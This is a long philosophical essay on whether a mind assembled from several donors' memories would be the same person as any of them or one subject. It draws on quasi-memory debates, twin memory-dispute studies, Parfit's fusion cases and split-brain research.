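Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), objected that quasi-memory assumes memories have a core that is neutral about whose past is being remembered. A woman who feels that her legs are crossed doesn't first learn that somebody's legs are crossed and then work out that they are hers. If someone secretly connected her nerves to another person's legs, she would still feel that her own were crossed, and she would be mistaken. Evans thought memory was similar to this bodily awareness, in that to recall the barn from the inside is to seem to recall being there oneself. On his view, a composite that was never there would be under an illusion about its own past, rather than having a new way of knowing about Ben's.

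David Wiggins, who defended a similar view in *Sameness and Substance Renewed* (2001), argued that we can't assume the idea of memory still makes sense once the rememberer's identity is removed from it. As things are, a man who "remembers" doing what his brother did has misremembered. If this no longer counts as a mistake, defenders of quasi-memory have to explain what does. Shoemaker can answer that a quasi-memory is mistaken when it doesn't match the experience that caused it. But Wiggins's side can ask him which causes are "of the right kind", since the only known examples are of people remembering their own lives.

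Philosophers still disagree about whether this revives Butler's circle. John McDowell has argued that it does. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) rejects his argument, using a distinction that Annalisa Coliva drew between two types of immunity to error through misidentification.

Evans seems right about what having such a memory would be like, and Parfit more or less concedes this in his description of Jane. But the memory could still give Jane knowledge about Paul. She could describe a detail of the square that Paul had never mentioned to anyone, and he could confirm it. She needs to know about the operation to work out that Paul was the one who saw it, so part of her knowledge is inference, as Evans would insist, but the detail itself came from the copied trace. That is enough for Shoemaker, whose theory requires only a causal link that can be described without settling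 whose mental states it connects. Such a link can exist even if every memory it produces makes the person who has it feel, falsely, that they were there.

This is less comforting for the composite, because Jane has to correct for that false impression about only one holiday, while the composite would have it about everything it recalled from before it was made.

### What a memory loses when it moves

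Marya Schechtman thinks Parfit chose an easy case in Venice, because almost any tourist could have had that view of the church. In *Personhood and Personal Identity* (1990), she asks what would happen if Jane received a memory full of somebody's private life, such as the philosopher Edward Casey's memory of an ordinary evening at the cinema with his wife and children. If Jane seemed to recall an outing with her own wife and children, she would be deluded about who she was. If she saw a strange woman and strange children, she wouldn't have Casey's memory, because they weren't strangers to him. And if she didn't know why these people were together or why the evening was worth remembering, the scene might hardly make sense to her.

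*Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to Schechtman and two other critics, calls her view constitutive holism. On this view, what a memory is about depends partly on its place in the rest of a person's psychology, so a transplanted memory must lose some of its content. The reply cites amnesia and multiple personality disorder as evidence against this, presumably because such patients lose touch with much of their past, yet their remaining memories are still about the same things. The reply also appeals to fission. When one person divides into two, each has the whole of the original psychology, so a memory can be transferred along with the rest of the psychology it belonged to.

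The example of fission works for copies but not for composites. A full copy of Ann would remember her promise to her sister along with their quarrels and forty years of knowing her, so it would have everything that gave the promise its meaning. The composite would remember the promise with perhaps a third of that context, and would also remember Ben's brother. Amnesia isn't a close parallel either, because a patient who loses twenty years of memories doesn't have someone else's in their place.

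Conscious Entities raises the more basic doubt that memories may not be separate items. People can recall that zebras don't wear waistcoats, though it is hardly plausible that their brains had stored that fact. Much of what Ann knows about her sister may be like this, available when she needs it but not stored anywhere an engineer could find it. The blog concludes that only an "unbelievably perfect copy" of a donor's brain could have the donor's memories. That seems too strong, at least if a memory can survive in part. Schechtman's argument, too, shows only that some content is lost. Memories also change meaning over a person's own life, and a man who thinks of his mother differently after her funeral still remembers her.

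### Two kitchens

When Ann was seven, she used to sit at a table with a yellow oilcloth while her mother fried onions and her sister kicked her. When Ben was the same age, he used to sit on a stone kitchen floor while his father sharpened chisels by the stove. The composite has both memories, and each kitchen seems to it to be the one it grew up in.

Some of these details would fit almost any life. One child could have smelled the onions and felt the cold stone in anyone's kitchen. The parents are harder to combine, because the composite remembers one family at the table and another by the stove, and can't recall the two ever meeting. It isn't clear what it would mean by "home", or whom it would miss.

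The engineer could remove the people from the memories and leave only the rooms. Shoemaker points out in a note that a vague or incomplete memory matches a wider range of past experiences than a detailed one, so the composite would still quasi-remember truly, but it would quasi-remember less. Schechtman would say that the composite had lost what mattered, and for Ann's kitchen she would probably be right, since hardly anyone treasures a memory of the furnishings alone.

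Moving Ann's mother to Ben's stove would make the childhood more coherent, but the new scene would fail Shoemaker's test. It matches no experience that anyone had, even though each half comes from a real one.

A subtler method is to leave both kitchens unchanged and add an invented memory of moving house in between. The composite would then have two true scenes and a false reason for thinking that one child sat in both. An editor who wanted a believable childhood would probably choose this method, since it needs the least invention. It would also be the hardest deception for the composite to detect.

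These edits remove the contradiction but make the memory either less detailed or less true. Conscious Entities argues that the mind makes up much of the sensory detail even in ordinary people's true memories. If that's right, getting the colour of the oilcloth wrong doesn't disqualify the composite's memory of the kitchen, since the same mistake wouldn't disqualify Ann's. This reasoning doesn't extend to an edit that puts a different mother in the kitchen.

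The engineer could also leave the memories unchanged and tell the composite whose kitchens they were. It would then know what Jane knows, and its memories would be as good as quasi-memories can be, but it would also know that it had no childhood.

In On the Media's *What's So Bad About Being A Replicant?*, Alison Landsberg, who studies memory in mass culture, argues that what the replicants do with their memories matters more than whether the memories are authentic. She has a point about comfort, and about skills, since Rachael plays the piano beautifully no matter who took the lessons. But people also rely on memories to find out what happened. K goes looking for his parents because of a memory that belongs to someone else. A composite that went looking for the mother at the stove would find that no such woman had existed.

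### Borrowed stories and disputed falls

Ordinary people sometimes claim one another's experiences too. Brown, Croft Caderao and colleagues (2015), in *Borrowing Personal Memories*, surveyed students about telling other people's stories as if they were their own, with no way to check whether the answers were honest. The most common motive was to make the experience a permanent part of their own past, though some did it just to keep a conversation going or to look good. According to New York Magazine's *Alan Brown, Psychology, great story, do you mind if I steal it?* (2015), 46% of the 447 students who took the online survey admitted to passing off someone else's story as their own, 32% had improved their own stories with stolen details, and 53% had heard somebody else tell a story stolen from them.

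Most of this is closer to fibbing than to quasi-memory, because a student who tells someone else's anecdote as his own usually knows where he got it. The more relevant figure, from a Gulf News article on this research, is that over a third of those surveyed were sometimes unsure whether something had happened to them or to somebody else. Elizabeth Marsh, one of the researchers, told the paper that people who keep retelling a borrowed story can come to believe it.

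People also add details from someone else's memory to their own without taking on the whole story. SMU, where Brown works, describes a study in which Celia Harris and colleagues asked students in Sydney to recall four events, such as their first day at university. The students then listened to another person's memories of the same kinds of event, and 90% later included at least one of that person's details in their own. The students had experienced these events themselves, so the study shows how easily people add others' details to a real memory, but not that they acquire entire episodes from strangers.

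Twins can even disagree about which of them an event happened to, as the 2001 report *Twins dispute memory ownership* describes. In one pair, both remembered being sent home from school for wearing a short skirt, though only one of them had been. The researchers interviewed 20 same-sex pairs of adult twins and gave them 45 cue words, such as "bicycle". According to the Independent's *Mind bending*, 14 of the pairs (70%) produced disputed memories. There were 36 such memories in all, and 21 of the disputes came to light only during the interviews. When the team asked another 40 pairs whether they had any disputed memories, 26 pairs (65%) said they did.

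One pair of twins, aged 54, argued about which of them had fallen while roller skating when they were eight or nine. They agreed that it happened at the old tennis court, on which friend was with them, and that one twin had skated home to fetch their mother while the other lay hurt. Each was sure that she was the one who fell and offered vivid details as proof, but at least one of them must have been wrong.

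In a 2006 follow-up, *Disputes over memory ownership*, Sheen, Kemp and Rubin collected 77 disputed memories, 71 of them from 42 pairs of twins, and sorted most of them by type.

| Type of event | "It was me" | "It was the other one" | Uncertain or both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misfortune | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrongdoing | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Achievement | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gift | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Daring | 3 | 0 | 0 |

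Six events count as both misfortune and wrongdoing, such as a child eating half a jar of mustard and being sick. People claimed about 79% of the misfortunes for themselves but only 14% of the wrongdoings. So they seem to claim the memories that earn them sympathy or credit and attribute the embarrassing ones to someone else. A composite with the same bias might accept Cleo's lessons as its own more readily than Ben's fire.

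Parents could not reliably settle these disputes. Six parents of twins each described ten events that had happened to only one of their children. The twins disagreed with each other about two of these 60 events, but they agreed with each other and contradicted the parent about ten. Disputes also occur between other siblings and between friends, though much less often. Sheen and colleagues can't say whether people other than twins make fewer such mistakes or just have fewer chances to discover them.

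All this makes it hard to believe that feeling that one was there proves that one was. It also counts against the idea that another person's experience would be unintelligible in a new mind, because the twin who is wrong about the skates finds nothing odd in her memory. She is mistaken only about who fell, much as Evans would expect.

But her memory almost certainly isn't a quasi-memory, because no trace passed from her sister's brain to hers. She was probably at the tennis court, and over the years she seems to have come to remember a fall she watched or heard about as her own. The twins were also under ten, on average, when the disputed events happened. The events were minor, and none involved a death or an injury serious enough for hospital, so they are poor evidence about whether anyone could mistake Ann's memory of the deathbed for their own.

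Schechtman could also point out how little the twin had to adjust. She had the same mother as her sister, and she knew the tennis court and the skates. When she took over her sister's memory of the fall, everything around it was already part of her own childhood. A memory of Ben's kitchen would not fit into Ann's childhood in this way.

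## Would a composite be the same person as any of its donors?

Suppose the composite says that it is Ann. It may well be sincere, because it seems to remember the deathbed in the first person. But it also seems to remember setting fire to the barn, which is as good a reason to say that it is Ben.

The composite can't be both Ann and Ben. Identity is transitive, so if Ann were the composite and the composite were Ben, Ann would be Ben. But Ann and Ben are two people, with different parents and different lives. The same reasoning applies to Cleo, so the composite can be the same person as at most one of its donors.

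This proves only that the composite is at most one of its donors. To conclude that it is none of them, one must also assume that nothing could make it Ann rather than Ben. That is hard to deny if the engineer took equal shares from each. But if nearly the whole mind is Ann's and only the memory of the burning barn is Ben's, most people would say that the composite is Ann with a strange new memory.

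### One into two, and two into one

Copying a person raises the reverse problem, fission, in which one person becomes two. Parfit imagines a traveller who uses a machine that scans his body, destroys it and builds a replica on Mars. One day he tries a new version that leaves his body on Earth but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He can talk to the replica by video link, and when he pinches himself the replica feels nothing. They are clearly two people, so they can't both be the man who entered the machine.

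The man with the old body is the obvious choice there. Parfit's case is like Shoemaker's divided brain, but the surgeons put the two halves into the bodies of the man's identical brothers, so neither person who wakes up has the old body. Each would have counted as him if the other half of the brain had perished, so choosing between them would be arbitrary.

Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* compares this with identical twins, who form when an early embryo splits, as about one in 200 does. The twins are two different individuals, so they can't both be the embryo they came from. In the reverse case, two early embryos occasionally fuse and grow into one child, called a chimera, though neither embryo has memories to contribute.

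If Ann is copied and survives, she competes with the copy for the claim to be Ann. If the scan kills her, the copy has no competitor, and many philosophers would then accept that it is Ann. With a composite, the donors compete with one another, and their deaths don't remove the competition. Ben's claim to have become the composite rests on what he contributed, which his death doesn't change. Even when all three donors are dead, each has as good a claim as the other two.

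### Links from day to day

Parfit sets out a psychological theory on which direct mental connections make someone the same person over time. Such a connection holds when a person remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness means that these connections hold, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

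Someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no other person is also continuous with the earlier one. The last condition handles fission but not fusion, because it excludes only a second successor. Suppose Ann and Ben die in the scanner and the engineer merges their whole minds. The composite is the only person continuous with Ann and the only person continuous with Ben. It therefore meets the conditions for being each of them, which again implies that Ann is Ben.

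The results are stranger if some of the donors survive. Suppose Ann and Ben survive the scan and only Cleo dies. Ann and Ben each have a successor besides the composite, but Cleo doesn't. The composite then passes the test for being Cleo but not for being Ann or Ben, even though it contains no more of her than of them.

In a corrected reprint of Parfit's book, the theory that requires the same brain rules out continuity that takes a "branching" form. We can easily extend that ban to psychological continuity and to branches that join. A composite that merges whole minds would then not be the same person as any of its donors. A patchwork with only a few memories from each donor would not be any of them even without the ban, because no donor is strongly connected to it. The same is true of an average of the donors' minds, unless knowledge that everyone has counts as a connection to everyone.

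Under a stricter rule, memories must have their normal cause. This requires enough of the same brain to survive, so no artificial composite would be the same person as any of its donors. Parfit would allow any cause. He compares this to giving a blind man artificial eyes. Even if we refuse to call what the man does seeing, it is just as good.

### The closest candidate

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person continues as their closest continuer. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, summarises this as the view that a person continues as the later person most similar to them. Nozick also required the later person to be close enough, and to have features that come from the earlier one.

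This works for copies. If Ann is alive, she is her own closest continuer, and if she is dead, her copy is. But a merger of three dead donors is the closest continuer of all three, so we also need to ask which donor is the merger's closest predecessor. If the donors tie, the merger is none of them. A patchwork that is mostly Ann could be Ann, but one made of small, equal shares is not anyone who existed before, and nor is the average.

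Bernard Williams objected to theories of this kind. He thought that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between the two of us, not on what happens to other people. Composites raise the same objection, because on these theories adding a donor may stop a mind from being Ann, though it can't turn a mind into Ann. If the engineer builds a mind after Ann's death with everything of hers in it, that mind is Ann. If he also adds everything of Ben's, it isn't, even though Ann's contribution is the same.

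A defender of the theory could reply that Ben's contents change the effect of Ann's. Her love of quiet has a different effect in a mind that also has his love of company. The reply is fair where their characters conflict, but not where they merely coexist. Williams also demands that something as important as identity not depend on a trivial fact, and Parfit thinks no plausible theory can satisfy both of Williams's demands.

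Wiley defends a different view of copies, in which a stream of consciousness divides like a cell and neither branch has priority over the other. Applied to merging instead of splitting, this view would make the composite an equal descendant of Ann, Ben and Cleo. That seems true, but descending from them isn't enough to make it the same person as any of them.

### Two people with one future

David Lewis's account of persons would allow Ann and Ben both to survive as the composite. He thought of a person as a series of stages, each a brief slice of a life, and held that two persons could share some stages. Uzquiano explains in *Survival and Identity* that, on this view, fission involves two persons all along, who share their stages until the split. We can still count one person before the split and two after it if we count persons who share a stage at a given time as one. deRosset (2023) compares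 the two persons to highways that run together and then separate.

On this account, a person is a series of stages, and two people can share some of them. If Ann and Ben merge, they have separate stages before the operation and the same stages afterwards. They are still different people, because their pasts differ. The merger creates no new person, and when the composite says "I", all of its donors are speaking.

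Whether a patchwork or an average is the same person as a donor depends on what connects the stages of one person's life. Gustafsson notes that the connection could be psychological, physical or phenomenal (lying in experience itself). If it is psychological, as Lewis thought, having a few of a donor's memories probably isn't enough to be that donor, and an average has even less that is distinctive of any donor. If it is physical, even a merger is not the same person as any donor when it runs on new hardware.

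Parfit calls Lewis's proposal elegant and ingenious, but thinks that views of this sort distort our concept of a person too much. deRosset isn't sure that they do, and mentions corporations. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit also doubts that the proposal lets Lewis agree with common sense that identity matters while also holding, as he wanted to, that mental continuity does. Still, the proposal is consistent, and anyone who insists that all the donors live on in the merger will need something like it.

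### Animals, brains and souls

Animalists, of whom Eric Olson is the best known, hold that each of us is a human organism. On this view, Ann is an animal, and no artificial mind is that animal, not even a perfect copy of her, so the number of donors makes no difference. Practical Ethics reaches the same result for a patient who uploads his mind before his body is buried. If he was an organism, he is dead, however much the upload thinks like him. The main objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved Ann's cerebrum into another woman's skull, most people would expect Ann to wake up in the other woman's body, though Olson thinks they are mistaken.

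Other philosophers require only that the brain survive. Thomas Nagel suggested that each of us essentially is our brain, and what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion requires that enough of the brain survive to be the brain of a living person. All three kinds of artificial composite fail this test too. But if engineers joined Ann's and Ben's living brains into one mind, enough of both brains would survive, and a defender of the theory would again need the ban on branching.

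If people are souls, the composite is Ann if and only if it has her soul. Roderick Chisholm thought that questions about identity always have a definite answer, even if all our usual tests break down. But we couldn't learn the answer from the composite's memories. Locke and Kant pointed out that memories could pass from one soul to the next, so a composite with Ann's soul might remember mostly Ben's life. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, also raises the questions of whether a patient would get a new soul if an operation drove out the old one, and whether anybody could tell afterwards.

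The table assumes that all the donors are dead, that they contributed equally, and that the composite runs on artificial hardware.

| View | Patchwork of a few memories each | Average of many brains | Merger of whole minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching or joining | None of the donors | None, if shared knowledge doesn't count | None |
| Closest continuer and closest predecessor | None | None | None, because they tie |
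| Lewis's shared stages | None | None, if shared knowledge doesn't count | All of them |
| Animalism | None | None | None |
| Same brain | None | None | None |
| Souls | At most one, and nobody can tell which | At most one, and nobody can tell which | At most one, and nobody can tell which |

The agreement in the first two columns is impressive because these philosophers have little else in common. Mergers are the only kind of composite they seriously disagree about.

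### Whether it matters that nobody is the same

Parfit thinks we worry too much about these answers. In the case of the divided brain, he concludes that he is neither of the people who wake up. But each of them has everything Parfit would have needed to survive as that person if the other hadn't existed, so the only problem is that there are two. He compares someone who regards this as death to someone who regards taking a drug that could double his years of life as death. The only difference, he says, is that after a division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

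Parfit defines personal identity as relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity, plus uniqueness. Whether R is unique depends on whether someone else also stands in that relation, which doesn't change the relation itself. So he argues that most of what we value in our own survival must be R, which can hold without identity.

This is only limited comfort to Ann if she is about to become part of a merger. A division leaves two people exactly like the original, but the person who wakes after a fusion isn't wholly like anyone. Parfit admits that this makes it less absurd to regard fusion as death. He imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. The one who wakes up quasi-remembers both lives and keeps any compatible tastes and plans, such as a wish to see the Palladios in Venice and a wish to see the Giottos in nearby Padua. Opposed traits weaken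 or cancel out. In his example, a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates him, and the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". A handout on his earlier account (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019) gives the example of optimism and pessimism, which one person can't combine.

He sees no mystery in who this person is. The new person can't be both of the people who fused, so the best description is that it is neither. How bad that is for each of them depends on how closely they are connected to the new person and whether they value its features. A man who lost his laziness, his fear of flying and his memories of a wretched life might welcome the change. Ann might be glad to gain Cleo's ability to play. But if something in Ben cancelled out Ann's love for her nephew, she might think the merger nearly as bad as dying.

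Parfit (1971) had already argued in *Personal identity* that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. This lets Ann rank the outcomes, which she can't do from the table. A full copy would preserve most of what she cares about in surviving, and a merger a good deal of it, at some risk. A patchwork would preserve very little, and the average next to nothing, so neither should console her if she is dying.

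### Halfway to Greta Garbo

To argue that identity can be indeterminate, Parfit imagines a range of operations on himself, which he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the mildest, surgeons replace none of his cells. In the next, they replace a few with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's when she was 30, and he wakes with a few of her apparent memories and a new enjoyment of acting. Each further operation replaces more cells. In the last, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. The operations in the middle produce someone about equally connected to both, which Parfit calls artificial fusion. In this report's terms, that person is a composite with two donors.

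Slides from the University of Notre Dame list three possible answers to when Parfit stops existing. The first is that he survives every operation, which is hard to believe because the last one leaves only a replica of Garbo. The second is that there is a sharp cut-off, but then one more cell and one more changed memory would make the difference between life and death. No experiment could find this cut-off, because someone from the middle of the range who sincerely claimed to be Parfit would not thereby prove that he was. The third is that, after some of the operations, it is neither true nor false that he has survived. The slides compare this to a poor professor who receives one cent every second. After ten years he has $3.1 million and is certainly rich, but no particular cent made him rich.

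*Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives an argument against the view that it could be indeterminate whether the person who wakes up is me. Suppose that person sees a white room. If it is indeterminate whether that person is me, it is also indeterminate whether I see a white room. But it seems that whether I see one can't be indeterminate. The notes suggest, half-seriously, that perhaps one should believe in souls.

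The argument is weaker than it looks. Somebody definitely sees the room, and the person who wakes can be certain of seeing it. But it is indeterminate whether this counts as something that happened to the patient who went under the anaesthetic. Anyone who insists that it must either count or not is assuming what Parfit denies.

Kent (2019) is more cautious in *Replication Ethics* and thinks science might yet discover facts about identity that we can't now imagine. Before anyone knew about genes, it might have been reasonable to say that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Kent allows that a discovery might show that a person can have only one successor. By the same reasoning, a discovery might show that a composite continues only one of its donors. But none could show that it is identical with two of them, because that is logically impossible.

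The more donors a composite has, the easier it is to say whether it is the same person as any of them. A composite of two equal donors falls in the middle of the spectrum, where the question is hardest. With a hundred equal donors, each contributes one per cent and is about as far from the composite as Parfit is from a person who is 99% Garbo, so the answer for each donor is closer to a plain no.

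### Counting to fifty

That conclusion assumes that the donors contribute different things. Parfit's threshold can be used to check what happens when they don't, though he never claimed it was precise. Suppose a person usually has 100 direct connections to themselves a day earlier, so strong connectedness needs 50. Suppose also that a composite holds 100 units, and that each unit from a donor makes one connection to that donor.

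If four donors each pass on 25 distinct units, none of them meets the threshold for being the same person as the composite. The composite has a full set of 100 units, but Ann, for example, contributed 25 and would need to have contributed 50. The criterion needs no added condition about branching here, because no donor meets it and so there are no rival candidates.

A composite could also be made from only Ann and Ben, who speak the same language, can tie their shoes, and know that fire burns. If this shared knowledge makes up 60 units, the engineer puts it into the composite once, then adds 20 units that only Ann has and 20 that only Ben has, for a total of 100. Ann and Ben each have 60 + 20 = 80 of those units. Both are far above the threshold, but they can't both be the composite.

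The result depends on how one counts the shared units.

| Treatment of the 60 shared units | Ann | Ben | Needed | Who passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them for both | 80 | 80 | 50 | Both |
| Leave them out of the totals only | 20 | 20 | 50 | Neither |
| Leave them out of the totals and the threshold | 20 | 20 | 20 | Both, just |
| Count them for Ann, whose brain the engineer copied | 80 | 20 | 50 | Ann |
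| Count half for each | 50 | 50 | 50 | Both, just |

Counting shared units toward every donor has an absurd result. Once the donors share 50 units, each of them passes the test for strong connection, however many donors there are. An average of a thousand brains would then be strongly connected to a thousand people, mainly because they all have ordinary skills such as using a spoon.

Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, starting with a woman called Eve. The fiftieth in line from her still has many of her factual memories, and general abilities such as how to speak or swim, but none of the features that set Eve apart from the rest of the community. In Parfit's terms, no distinctive connections remain between them. Distinctive connections seem the right ones to count in deciding whether a composite is Ann in particular.

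But then the threshold should exclude shared knowledge too, because such knowledge also makes up much of what connects an ordinary person to who they were yesterday. If 60 of Ann's usual 100 connections are shared knowledge, 40 are distinctive, and the threshold is half of those, or 20. Ann has exactly 20 distinctive connections to the composite, and so does Ben, so both meet it. They tie because Parfit's rule requires "at least half". If it required "more than half", two donors could not both meet it through distinctive connections alone in a composite no larger than an ordinary mind. They would still tie in a merger that kept everything from both.

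Shared knowledge probably helps make the composite a working mind without making it anyone in particular. The theory requires the right kind of cause, so perhaps each shared unit should count towards the donor it was copied from. Then if the engineer copied the 60 shared units, such as language and how to tie shoelaces, from Ann's brain, the composite would be Ann. If he had copied them from Ben's, the resulting mind would have been exactly the same, but it would have been Ben. It is very hard to believe that who somebody is could depend on which of two identical files an engineer opened. In an average, the question of which donor a unit came from may have no answer, because both brains contributed to the same setting.

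Counting connections day by day also makes identity depend on how quickly the engineer works. If he assembles the four-donor composite overnight, only 25 of Ann's 100 connections reach the next morning, so the chain from her breaks. But suppose he starts with a full copy of her after her death and replaces one unit a day with one from the other donors. After 75 days the mind contains the same 25 units of hers, but 99 of the 100 connections held over each day, so the chain never broke and by Parfit's test this mind is Ann. Two minds could then be exactly alike, though only one of them is Ann. Parfit can answer this because he thinks direct connectedness matters as well as continuity, and by that measure Ann has lost equally much in both cases.

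### Albob

Sotala and Valpola call the mind that would result from merging two men, Albert and Bob, "Albob". They offer several interpretations of who Albob would be and don't choose between them.

They write that on some psychological theories, Albob really is both Albert and Bob. Some versions may require the original thought processes to continue in him, while others require only that he have both men's memories. If this is a claim about identity, it implies that Albert and Bob are the same man, so it can't be right as it stands. Anyone who wants to keep the idea would have to either adopt Lewis's stages or make a weaker claim, for instance that much of each man lives on in Albob.

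On theories that allow only one continuous person, either Albert or Bob might be Albob, but not both. Sotala and Valpola add that such theories might instead count Albob as an entirely new person, made from two who no longer exist. That answer fits better if the two men contributed equally, provided the theory excludes competing predecessors as well as competing successors. Sotala and Valpola also ask whether Albert and Bob died to produce him. Parfit would say that neither man is Albob, but that this need not be as bad for them as dying.

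They expect Albob to feel that he is both men, whichever theory is right, because he remembers doing what each of them did. He probably would, but that wouldn't make it logically possible for him to be both.

They also consider whether Albob could split again. Suppose engineers connect the two minds for ten minutes and then disconnect them. Hardly anyone would say that Albert and Bob cease to exist when the connection starts, that Albob lives for ten minutes, and that two new men go home to Albert's and Bob's families. But all of this follows if a person can't survive any joining or branching.

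Parfit imagines people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, so that each of them exists for only half a year. The word "I" would cover too little of their lives to be much use, so he suggests that they talk about past and future selves, to whom they are more or less closely connected. Albob could likewise call Albert and Bob two of his past selves. This is a weaker claim than saying he is either of them, and much easier to defend.

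## Would a composite be one subject or several?

Albob can call Albert and Bob his past selves only if he is a single subject. But joining the two men's brains might instead leave two subjects of experience who share memories, each of whom means only himself when he says "I". The same could happen to Ann, Ben and Cleo.

The number of people whose memories a mind holds doesn't determine how many points of view it contains. Parfit's Jane has memories from two people but a single point of view. If two copies of Ann wake in separate rooms, there are two points of view, though all the memories come from one person. Sotala and Valpola distinguish a mind that receives someone else's memories but goes on thinking in its own way from minds that also merge their thinking. They expect a merged mind to have either one conscious thought process or several, depending on the design. They see a use for several,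 since a mind with more than one focus of attention could do many things at once. Ann, Ben and Cleo could therefore share all their memories and still be three subjects.

This is mainly a problem for mergers, because a patchwork or an average has only one mind to do the remembering.

### What it takes to be one subject

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, explain unity of consciousness with the example of a man called Marcel. He feels warm tea in his mouth, tastes the cake crumbs in it and remembers his days in Combray, and he has these experiences together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that is as large as it can be while each experience is unified with all the others.

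Suppose the composite hears a piano while it recalls the burning barn. If the sound and the memory are parts of a single experience, one subject has both. If one part of the composite hears the piano, another recalls the barn, and nothing has both experiences, there are two subjects.

A subject in this sense may be less than a person. Parfit imagines taking a physics exam with a device that lets him temporarily disconnect the two halves of his brain. With fifteen minutes left, he thinks of two ways to solve the last problem, so he works on one with each half, then reconnects the halves and remembers doing both. While the halves are disconnected, there are two streams of experience, but most people would say that only one person is taking the exam.

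### Cutting a brain in two

The best evidence about divided consciousness comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading. The left half of the brain receives visual information from the right of where the patient is looking, controls the right hand and usually controls speech. The right half receives visual information from the left and controls the left hand.

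de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient known as Joe. When experimenters flashed the word "Texas" on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but what he said showed that he had no idea why. In another test they flashed a digit on his left. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he guessed correctly. It looks like a game between two players. But de Haan and colleagues point out that one player who knew the digit and couldn't find the word for it might do the same.

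Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, give the simpler example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog", his left hand draws a fire, and he never reports a hot dog. Each half of his brain has understood its own word, but apparently no subject has combined the two.

For decades, the usual conclusion was that split-brain surgery leaves two conscious minds. Giulio Tononi included this view in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates. On his model, cutting the connections between the hemispheres replaces one highly integrated system with two smaller ones, though a much weaker system still spans both.

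Yair Pinto and his colleagues disputed the usual conclusion in 2017. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), they showed two patients objects at various places on a screen and asked whether anything had appeared. De Haan and colleagues report that split-brain patients can indicate, with either hand or in words, that something appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where it was. Pinto inferred that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

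Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the two halves could be cueing each other, with no single agent in control. An eye or face movement too small for an onlooker to see might be enough to show the other half where an object was, and the patients had had years to learn to use such cues.

Other results from split-brain patients don't settle the matter either. Most patients can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides of their visual field match, but they can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet. They also see movement when a dot on one side follows a dot on the other. They report feeling unchanged by the operation, and their friends and family seem to deal with one person. De Haan, Pinto, Volz and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient and that the answer may lie somewhere between one mind and two. A patient could be two agents who coordinate well,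 or one agent whose experience is like a film with the sound out of sync. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, proposes two overlaid streams of experience that only appear to be one.

This weakens Sotala and Valpola's argument from the split brain, which assumes that cutting the callosum makes two minds. If Pinto is right that the patients still have one mind, something other than the callosum must hold it together, perhaps the deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. Ann and Ben have no such connections between them, so linking them with only an artificial callosum might leave them as two people who know a great deal about each other.

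Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose callosum had been completely cut with a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. They expected the halves of his brain to share only visual information, but he also did well on tests of touch, language and the arrangement of coloured blocks, "as if his entire corpus callosum were intact". The other three had the usual difficulties. So joining Ann and Ben might take far fewer fibres than a whole callosum contains. However, the halves of BT's brain had worked together for 22 years before his operation and had almost six more to adapt before the first tests, while Ann's and Ben's brains would not have worked together before. The tests also measured what BT could do, which is only indirect evidence of how many subjects there were.

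### The Hogan sisters

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins, born in 2006, who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. The journalist Susan Dominus reported in 2011 that, according to their family, Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the sisters can report each other's sensations but have different personalities.

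Most of what is publicly known about the sisters comes from their family, journalists and a documentary, and it doesn't establish whether they share one experience of tasting ketchup or have two similar ones. But they do seem to be two people, so a link that carries sensations between brains isn't enough to merge two people into one.

### Can two subjects add up to a third?

William James thought that no link between several minds could make them one subject. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. If such a consciousness did appear, it would be a thirteenth mind rather than the sum of the twelve.

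Sam Coleman has a more recent version of the objection. Suppose Ann sees only red, Ben sees only blue, and they combine into a subject who sees both. If Ann's point of view survives inside the larger one, the larger one contains a perspective from which everything is red. But from the larger subject's perspective, some things are blue. It seems that Ann's perspective can't be part of the larger subject's, so she has been replaced.

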